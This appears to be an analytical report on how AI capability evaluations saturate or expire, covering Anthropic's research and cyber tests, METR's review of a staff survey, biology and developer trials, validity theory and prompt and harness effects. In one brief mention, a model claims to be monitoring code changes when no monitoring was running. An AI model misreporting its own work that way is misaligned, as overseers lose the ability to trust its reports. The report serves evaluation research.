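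The harness affected scores as much as the model did. Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with an experimental harness, more than twice its score with the standard one. Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard harness, so a reader comparing the two headline figures would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Anthropic also had to rerun Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited how much text some models could hold in memory during the tests. Open-ended scores are therefore comparable across model generations only if somebody keeps the old harness running and retests the old models on it.

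Even so, the open-ended design kept these tasks useful for measuring progress for at least five months after models passed the kernel threshold. However, Anthropic states that it did not use the results in its judgement about Mythos Preview, so the extra months did not affect the release decision or extend the tasks' life as applied evaluations.

### The staff survey and METR's review

Once the automated tests were no longer useful, Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It had run such surveys since at least May 2025 but had not relied on one so heavily before. The main question was whether three months of work on the model's harness and tools would have a more than 50 percent chance of enabling it to replace an entry-level researcher.

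Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five people in the last two groups. It reported that they had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds this reasoning inadequate. The survey's lowest option was "less than 50 percent", so respondents who saw a 1 percent chance and those who saw a 45 percent chance would have ticked the same box. Staff could see from the title and opening that the survey was about ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with only five people, all of whom had given answers that implied higher risk. One of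 them still didn't answer the question directly, so the correct result was that 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent.

METR also objects that the survey focused on the wrong danger. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research, no researcher would be fully replaceable, but progress could speed up enormously. Even if the sixteen answers about replacement were sincere and well calibrated, they would not rule this out.

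METR nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research with Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. What persuaded it were its own tests of the model, including estimates of its time horizon, and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use. Anthropic could not have known the latter when it released the model in February. METR also considered early results from MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark. Newer tests thus supplied part of the evidence that the old ones no longer could. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but METR reports that there were no redactions.)

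The survey lasted no longer than the tests it replaced. In April Anthropic asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50 percent chance that it could within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them with the respondents, but this time it did not do so. It based its decision mainly on everyday experience with the model, as judged by the executive responsible for the policy. In May it ran no survey for Claude Opus 4.8.

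METR's advice for future surveys should stay useful for longer. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent". These recommendations don't depend on which model is being discussed, so they support premise 2, but they would also cost very little to follow. Anthropic had to improvise a replacement for its tests shortly before a release, and a ready-made, well-designed survey would have been more useful to it then.

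### When the decision moves on

Opus 4.6 scored just below Anthropic's threshold on the hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but the result could no longer affect a decision. The model solved an average of 21.2 of the 45 tasks, each of which would take a software engineer more than an hour, and the threshold was 22.5. That threshold belonged to an early checkpoint, and Anthropic had already introduced the security measures that passing the checkpoint would have required. The score may also have been too low, because SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct solutions. A test with this fault can keep providing unwarranted reassurance.

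Anthropic had likewise started to act as if models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Because it could no longer clearly rule this out, it wrote the required case about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed separately. This made the exact capability score less important. The most useful effect of the saturated tests was arguably that losing evidence of safety led the company to take this precaution.

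By April the policy had changed. A model would now cross the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The old suites were a poor test of this. Anthropic argues that even doubling every researcher's productivity would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress, so a model could master every task in the suites, or harder versions of them, and remain below the new threshold.

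Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, no longer reports the old research tasks. It relies largely on a comparison with Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed. It supports the comparison with a capability index that combines many test scores, on which Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3. It also describes failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 work sessions, including one in which the model claimed to be monitoring code changes when no monitoring was running. The June card for Mythos 5 again compares the model with human engineers and with the trend in capabilities, and Anthropic adds that outside testing by METR was consistent with its conclusion.

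The index is the kind of measurement method that premise 2 describes, and it partly replaced several expired tests. But it depends on tests that still separate models, and it will have none to combine if the remaining ones saturate too. Anthropic calculated the score for Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

### Cyber tests with and without a ceiling

Anthropic's cyber tests have no formal threshold, so Anthropic used them to inform decisions about safeguards. Irregular, a security company, designed and ran a suite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Anthropic also used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. On a subset of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 percent on the first attempt in September 2025, Opus 4.5 solved 79 percent in November, and Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent in February 2026. Given 30 attempts, Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in the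 subset. In May, after Cybench had been useful to the company for about a year, Anthropic removed it from its system card because it was largely saturated.

In February, however, Anthropic declared that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber evaluations. This was wrong for CyberGym, one of the two it named, where Opus 4.6 had solved only 66 percent of 1,507 tasks on known software weaknesses. The test continued to distinguish between models for months. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, according to the card Anthropic published in May. With that many tasks, even the smallest of these gaps is about three standard errors. A company under pressure to release a model may dismiss a test too early, so a statement that a test has saturated is weaker evidence for premise 1 than a series of scores.

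Anthropic also added harder tests. One counts how many of 16 capabilities a model demonstrates when attacking known flaws in a browser component. Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 and Mythos Preview almost 10. In another, based on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 succeeded fully in 8.8 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8 percent. If progress continues at this rate, the Firefox test may soon stop being useful. The test uses crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, so a stronger model also helped make the next test possible.

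High scores also made the cyber tests useful for evaluating safeguards, because a safeguard test is informative only if the model could otherwise do the task. With safeguards switched on, Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym fell from 78.8 to 1.0 percent. Anthropic could reuse the tasks, harness and grading unchanged.

UK AISI's network range, a simulated corporate network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, has a shorter record. In April 2026 the institute reported that a model had completed all 32 steps for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 completions in 10 attempts. These samples are too small to estimate the rate of improvement well. Even if the true success rate had stayed at about one half, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large.

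Whether the range is obsolete depends on what a government wants to know. Governments learned in April that an AI model can carry out such an attack from start to finish, and no later result can change that. But the range can still measure how reliably models succeed, since even 6 out of 10 leaves plenty of room for improvement, and it can measure weaker models by the number of steps they complete. UK AISI could presumably keep it useful for longer by adding defences to the same network, which should cost less than building a new one.

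### Trials with people

Many of the most serious decisions depend on how much a model can help a person, but automated tests measure what it can do alone. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so new models are especially likely to make their results outdated. But these trials don't necessarily saturate quickly.

Anthropic has repeated one such trial across three models. Experts with doctorates wrote a detailed virology protocol with a model's help, and graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. The groups averaged 8.4 failures with Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic originally said that fewer than 4.5 failures would be an important sign of rising capability. By February 2026 it had lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. On either threshold, the trial still ruled out the dangerous level nine months after the release of Opus 4,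 by which time the automated research suites had mostly failed.

Moving the threshold further away makes any test last longer, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Still, its stated reason for the move, that users would struggle to carry out a protocol with more than a few critical errors, is plausible. The time limit also varied between rounds, with participants given two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. The number of failures fell with every extra day, so the time limit alone could explain the differences between the models. Keeping it constant would have been an easy way to make the three rounds comparable.

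In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. Some had access to AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the central sequence of tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent) did.

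With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled a success rate of 6.6 percent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of the individual tasks in a post hoc analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a substantial help. Because the analysis was post hoc, it is better treated as a reason for a larger trial than as a finding.

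The paper appeared in February 2026. Between the start of the trial and its publication, companies had released at least these frontier models:

- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September
- GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in November
- GPT-5.2 in December
- Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026

The model had become obsolete, but the test still left room to measure improvement, since about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the main sequence. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, although a funder could pay for one using the same tasks, grading and randomisation. The internet-only results might serve as a rough baseline, but a new trial would need its own control group because search engines and websites increasingly include AI-written answers.

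How long such a result stays useful also depends on whether the model showed the dangerous capability. If a 2025 model had clearly helped novices, governments could reasonably have assumed that later, more capable models would help at least as much. A finding of no clear benefit gives no reassurance about later models. Likewise, a completed attack on the network range remains informative, but a failed one does not. Evidence of safety therefore expires fastest, and Premise 1 is strongest for it. Such evidence includes Hong and colleagues' result and most of the results that companies use to justify a release.

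### A trial that lost its control group

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. They took 19 percent longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

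METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it could not trust the results. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the remaining tasks were probably those on which AI helped least. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

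The raw results suggested that developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4 percent faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, and METR thought they probably understated the benefit. The tasks on which AI was forbidden were no longer a fair comparison with the rest.

This failure counts against premise 2. Random assignment is among the best-established methods in science, and its principle still holds, but the trial depended on developers being willing to work without AI, and within about a year too few were. A better theory of measurement would not have made more of them willing. METR had cut the hourly rate from $150 to $50, and might have kept a more usable control group by paying more. It could also have randomised something developers minded less, such as which AI tool they used, but that would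 have compared two tools without measuring the effect of AI as a whole.

The first trial's main result soon went out of date, but the gap it found between what developers believed and what happened has stayed useful for longer. METR drew on that gap in 2026 when it doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge how much a model would affect their own work. A study of early-2025 tools thus helped expose a weakness in a release decision about a much newer model. METR has not shown that people misjudge the newer tools by as much, or even in the same direction, so this use of the finding rests on a reasonable assumption. A funder could not have paid for the lesson separately, because METR learned it by running the same trial.

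## Validity theory, audits and replications

Validity theory has the longest record of the methods that should transfer to later models, according to premise 2. Psychologists worked out its main ideas decades before language models existed. Its central concept is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or, in AI, reasoning.

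In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to validate a test when there is no known quantity to check it against. Psychologists can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a known amount of anxiety the way a shopkeeper checks a scale against a known weight. Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down how the construct, in this case anxiety, should relate to other things, a web of predictions they called a nomological network. If the questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, people should score higher before surgery than after it, and their scores should not depend on their vocabulary. Predictions that come true support both the questionnaire and the theory, while a failed prediction means at least one of them is wrong. They concluded that researchers validate particular inferences from a score, never the test itself, because one test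 can support some inferences and not others.

Samuel Messick later argued that the many kinds of validity in the textbooks are all evidence for a single judgement about whether a score justifies the meaning and use people give it. He included the social consequences of using the test in that judgement. His theory has lasted, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies it to the metrics researchers use to grade machine-written text, but specialists still disagree about what validity is. Lissitz and Samuelsen objected in 2007 that a test which reliably predicts something useful is worth having even if nobody can say what it measures, and Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, largely side with them.

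Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure, which he describes in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes out every inference between the test and the decision, states what each one assumes, and checks the doubtful assumptions. There are typically four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. If any of them fails, the score doesn't support the decision.

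### From a science exam to doing science

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and its developer concludes that it can do graduate-level science.

Scoring assumes that the answer key is right and that the software reads the model's answers correctly. Scoring is fairly reliable for a multiple-choice test, although Epoch AI found that the configuration of the test can move a GPQA score by several points. Lucky guesses matter little, since a model that knew 87 percent of the answers and picked at random among four options for the rest would score about 90 percent.

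Generalisation extends the score on these 198 questions to all questions of the same kind. The choice of questions alone creates a margin of error of about four points either way, so the model would probably score between 86 and 94 percent on a new set. That calculation assumes that the questions resemble a random sample and that the model has never seen them. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the experts who wrote the questions may have left out relevant topics. Leaked questions would undermine the estimate more than missing topics would. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for treating a benchmark score as evidence of broader ability: the model must not have trained on the test, and it must have learned the concepts behind it.

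The chain of inference fails at extrapolation, the step from answering exam questions to doing science. A graduate student has to decide what is worth measuring, design the experiment and notice weeks later that the result is wrong, and GPQA doesn't test any of these skills. Its Diamond set also keeps only questions whose answers experts agreed on, which excludes unsettled questions. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that scores predict later performance on specialised assessments, and no comparison with real graduate exams.

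The same inference works better for people, because someone who scores 90 percent has usually spent years in laboratories and learned the rest of the job there, whereas a model can acquire the exam skill alone. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns more generally that ideas such as ability and difficulty come from the study of human minds and may not suit generative models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI abilities "jagged", because systems that do well on some complex tasks can still go wrong in long projects through simple errors.

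Whether to use an AI system for a task depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, as well as on its ability. Accuracy of 90 percent is enough for suggesting papers to read but far too low for running a chemistry laboratory unsupervised.

The developer's conclusion may still be true. Models have become much better at scientific work since GPQA came out, but the best evidence for that is the work they have done. Inferring scientific ability from a checked proof of an open conjecture takes far less extrapolation than inferring it from an exam score.

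Writing out the chain for GPQA takes little work, and the same four links would apply to any future model. The evidence for the extrapolation link is expensive to gather and may not last. Suppose a 2024 study had shown that models with higher GPQA scores were more useful to working scientists. If developers then trained their models on exam-style questions, scores could rise without any gain in usefulness, and the 2024 result would mislead anyone who applied it to a 2026 model. Validity theory can therefore remain useful for new models after the results of a validation study have gone out of date.

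### Validity theory in AI research

Salaudeen and colleagues organise their framework around the claim being made. They apply it to three claims that someone might base on GPQA results. The claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry needs questions that cover those subjects and results that hold in other settings. The claim that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on them. The claim that it can reason needs every kind of evidence, including evidence that the score reflects more than memory. An advantage of this approach is that an imperfect test remains useful for a narrow claim, so nobody has to replace it. However, Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and don't test whether other reviewers would agree.

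In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a vague concept to a test. Their framework adds a written definition between the two. To measure how much demeaning text a system produces, they would first choose which social groups to consider, then list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and only then decide who counts the patterns and how. Members of those groups can then criticise the definition without understanding the software, perhaps by pointing out that it omits slurs.

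A careful definition could outlast several generations of models, which supports premise 2. But Wallach and colleagues say testers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A new generation of models will often count as a new context, so by their theory validation is a recurring expense. The paper has no data on whether the framework improves tests.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how far benchmark designers already follow such advice. They started with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and 29 expert reviewers accepted 445 of those. Of the accepted articles, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of these definitions were contested. About half (53.4 percent)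 offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These counts are rough. Two people reviewed each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also measures only what authors wrote down, and a sound test may have a poor write-up. Still, an error of several points wouldn't change the finding that most designers left out basic statistics. Bean and colleagues responded with eight recommendations and a checklist. They have not shown that benchmarks that follow the checklist last longer or make better predictions, and a funder would want that evidence before paying for more checklists.

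### A test of the theory on 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied validity theory to benchmark results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, discarded four that were saturated and four that had problems with answer formats, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and tests of different concepts should agree less.

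Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning failed this check because their rankings agreed about as closely with each other as with tests of their own kind. An analysis of individual answers, using item response theory, gave the same result. Estimating a separate ability for each test in a pair barely improved predictions, whether the pair was one reasoning test and one knowledge test or two reasoning tests. Safety benchmarks had the reverse problem. Tests of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often disagreed with others that had the same label. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

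The result for knowledge and reasoning is weaker than it looks. The open models in the sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A very large model probably beats a very small one at almost everything, so any two tests of ability would tend to agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. Knowledge and reasoning might separate clearly among models of similar strength.

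Desai and colleagues' result for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is more convincing. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Burnell and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in 2023 in data from the HELM benchmark suite, and Desai and colleagues set out to test it on a newer and mostly different set of models. A finding about one generation of models therefore correctly predicted a result for the next, which is the kind of evidence required to support premise 2.

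Desai and colleagues also split their sample at October 2024 into 27 older and 26 newer models, and report that their findings hold in both groups. This is weaker support, because they made the comparison after collecting all the data and had made no predictions beforehand.

However, BBQ counts against premise 3. Three years after the first warning, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. The research was correct and it lasted, but it seems to have changed very little.

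### Two audits of coding benchmarks

An auditor can apply the same procedure to many benchmarks, so audits are another way to test whether methods transfer. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. It was already the product of a 2024 audit, in which OpenAI had software developers screen problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that the developers judged sound.

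OpenAI examined the benchmark again in February 2026, studying 138 problems that models often failed. It found flawed test cases in at least 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It withdrew that advice in July after estimating that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks were broken.

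The two percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems for their high failure rate. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16 percent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, although the other 362 may contain more. SWE-bench Pro may therefore be more defective than SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-bench Verified, bad tests also lowered scores while leaked problems raised them, so a reader can't tell from a published score which error was larger.

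Auditing itself transferred to a newer benchmark, where it exposed serious faults as it had in the old one. But knowing that a test should accept correct solutions did not prevent the faults. The principle is obvious, and screening for such defects was one purpose of the 2024 exercise, yet OpenAI recommended a successor about five months before it announced that nearly a third of the successor's tasks were broken. Experts able to recognise the broken tasks would have expected to find about 15 in a random sample of 50. The missing step was a few weeks of skilled labour before the recommendation, which a new theory of validity would not have supplied.

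Defects in a benchmark also matter more as models improve. When models fail most problems, a defective sixth of the benchmark hardly affects the comparison between them. Once they solve most of the sound problems, the defective ones make up a large share of those they still fail. A benchmark that passed inspection when models were weak may therefore need another inspection later, which adds to the recurring cost.

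### What happens when researchers remake a test

According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. Part of the reason is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong.

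The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs using the original recipe for the ImageNet test set. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) used a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. The main model designs of the past decade, trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

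Language models give less reason for confidence. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) reports that scores on a benchmark often predict scores on similar tests so reliably that an exception can be a sign of leaked questions. Bean and colleagues describe one such exception, in which scores dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions like those in the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K. Rankings of language models may also be less reliable than ImageNet rankings, because each AI company chooses its own training data, while competing ImageNet models learned from the same photographs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that one family of models can look better than another only because it has had more practice at the kind of task on the test. They propose giving every model the same practice before comparing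 them, which outsiders can rarely do with closed models.

Even a faithful rerun of a benchmark can change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM on 14 shared benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of them, which is good agreement, but only 0.25 on the other four. HELM had shown models worked examples first, whereas Desai and colleagues gave them only instructions, and the scoring software couldn't read the format of many answers. On one benchmark, models were told to answer in a single word although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. Only three models appear in both datasets, so neither correlation is precise.

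Independent replications are also rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement must come from different test settings, which most reports don't describe fully enough to reproduce.

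Stable rankings would help a customer who wants the best model, but an applied evaluation usually compares a score with a threshold, so the score itself has to be right. If scores fall by 12 points on a remade test, a model that passed at 85 percent would score 73, and a company with a threshold of 80 would reach the opposite decision. An inflated score makes a company too cautious when the test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, but it makes a model look safer than it is when the test measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests.

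### The cost of validating each new test

A sceptic could grant that validity theory has lasted for 70 years and still see little reason to fund it. It has lasted because it is general, but that also means it can't show whether any particular test is sound. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) repeats the old lesson of psychometrics that a good theoretical construct does not guarantee a working instrument. Somebody has to validate each new test, and the test may become obsolete soon afterwards.

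This objection is right about theory, which is already published, but some checks cost less than it implies. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, which would cost several thousand dollars at a rental price of a few dollars an hour, plus fees for closed models and the researchers' time. They published every answer and score, so the designer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and cheaply see which existing tests it resembles. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the field to adopt their approach would take a lot of work, but reply that any other improvement would too. That is fair, but it doesn't show that their approach is the best use of the effort.

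The cheap checks only compare tests with other tests. If every science benchmark rewarded exam technique, their results would agree and still be misleading. To show that a score predicts useful or dangerous work, somebody has to observe the work, often in trials as slow and expensive as the ones in biology and software development. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the stakes, so that a claim about medical triage would need to meet strict requirements and be independently replicated, while a claim about puzzle games would need much less. A funder following this advice would spend most of the validation budget on the few tests used to decide whether a dangerous model gets released, and would have to pay again when new models made the old evidence doubtful.

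## Experiments on elicitation across model versions

Even a well-validated test gives too low a score if the prompt is unclear or the harness discards information the model needs. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2 percent with a lot. A company with a danger threshold of 50 percent could have placed that model above or below it, depending on how hard its testers had worked. Premise 2 depends on whether the lessons testers learn about eliciting one model still hold for the next.

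### Techniques in order of effort

The quickest technique is to reword the prompt, which takes minutes. The best-known rewording is chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling the model to think step by step before answering. Adding worked examples to the prompt takes longer, because somebody has to find or write correct solutions to similar problems.

In repeated sampling, the model attempts each task several times, and testers count the task as solved if any attempt works. This requires computing time and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, but no ingenuity. It exaggerates the danger if a real attacker couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

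Designing a harness can take weeks. Among other things, testers decide whether the model works alone or alongside copies of itself that plan and criticise. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its main paper on time horizons, and less on the others.

Fine-tuning usually requires the most effort and access. Testers train the model further on good solutions to the task, so they need either the model's weights or a training service run by its developer. Outside testers often have neither for the most capable models.

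### Prompts on older and newer models

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran the most direct test of whether prompts transfer. They asked an older and a newer model from each of three families to write Python functions from real open-source projects, three times with each prompt, and checked the code with automatic tests. They dropped functions for which any model had failed to return usable code, which left 195.

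They compared a plain request with four alternatives. One added two worked examples, and another told the model to reason step by step. A third combined step-by-step reasoning with examples of right and wrong explanations, and the last asked the model to express its reasoning as code. The table shows how many more or fewer of the 195 functions each model solved with each alternative than with the plain request, averaged over the three runs.

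| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4o | Qwen2 7B, then Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B, then Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | +8.3, then +2.3 | −4.0, then +1.7 | +7.3, then +9.3 |
| Step by step | −1.0, then −1.7 | −2.3, then −1.0 | +6.7, then −3.0 |
| Right and wrong explanations | +6.7, then +7.7 | −3.7, then +4.7 | +4.3, then +9.7 |
| Reasoning as code | −6.0, then −2.7 | +0.3, then −1.3 | +5.3, then −3.3 |

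Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effect of a prompt changes differently between versions in each model family, and that testers should recheck their prompts whenever they adopt a new model. Telling the model to think step by step, for example, helped the older Mistral model but hurt the newer one, Mistral Large, so a tester who kept using that prompt would have underestimated Mistral Large. In Qwen, worked examples hurt the older model and mildly helped the newer one. The effect changed direction in five of the twelve comparisons, although in one of those five it was close to zero in the older model.

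The evidence that prompts become less useful in newer GPT models is much weaker. Step-by-step prompting hadn't helped GPT-3.5, so there was no benefit to lose, and the right and wrong explanations worked slightly better on GPT-4o than on its predecessor. Only the worked examples clearly helped less, by six functions out of 195. Rudyk and colleagues report no significance tests, and Qwen2.5's total also changed by six functions between runs with an identical prompt.

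A further problem with the GPT comparison is that GPT-4o's gain from worked examples differs between two studies by nearly as much as the reported difference between the two models. The study behind the comparison partly replicates earlier work by Khojah and colleagues, who also gave GPT-4o worked examples. On the same 195 functions, the examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in the earlier study but by only about 1.3 points in the replication, where GPT-3.5 gained 4.3 points.

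The Mistral change is larger, but the prompts may have stopped working because the model was bigger rather than because it was newer. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters, and its supposed predecessor has 7 billion. All three newer models also date from 2024, before most developers had trained their models to reason at length by default.

### Models that reason without being asked

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, cover that later change. They gave models about 4,300 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets, in subjects from medicine to industrial sensors, and compared a direct request for the answer with seven other prompting techniques. Eight of the model configurations did no reasoning unless the prompt asked for it. On these, five techniques that ask for reasoning raised average accuracy from 48.3 percent to between 52.2 and 53.0 percent, with no significant difference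 among the five.

On four configurations that reason on their own, none of the same five techniques changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points from a baseline of 70.8 percent. A sixth technique, in which the model first writes a background document and then answers from it, lowered accuracy by almost 3 points.

The likely explanation is that developers have built the benefit of the old prompts into the models. But the two groups contain different models, mostly Llama, Mistral and Granite in the first and GPT-OSS and Qwen3 in the second, so another difference between them might explain the contrast. A cleaner experiment would try every prompt on one model with reasoning on and off. Preet and colleagues made this comparison on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only with the direct request. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1.

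The 12.7 points matter more for testers than the 4 that disappeared. A tester in 2026 who carefully followed the best prompting advice from a few years earlier but left reasoning switched off would have missed most of GPT-5.4's possible improvement over its plain answers, because the useful setting was now in the model's options rather than the prompt. Once reasoning was on, increasing the reasoning allowance eightfold added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four models.

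How much a prompt helps also depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with maths and logic. A prompt that has stopped helping on multiple-choice questions may still help with other tasks.

Preet and colleagues also found a scoring error larger than any real effect of a prompt. One technique has the model write and answer its own practice questions before answering the real one, so its output contains several answers in the same format. Scoring software that read the first answer instead of the last changed the technique's measured accuracy by more than 30 points. Someone who hadn't looked at the outputs would have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about the technique.

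### One model under two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, which is the largest recent harness effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model was released, lists the results for every reasoning setting.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations into summaries. With the reasoning setting on "low", the gap was even wider, with scores of 17.5 percent on the standard harness and 98.0 percent on the other. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

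The standard harness score is useful for comparing companies' models, and the other score for estimating what a capable user could get out of Astra. Comparing one kind of score with the other is meaningless, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside the 7.8 percent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison was between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness.

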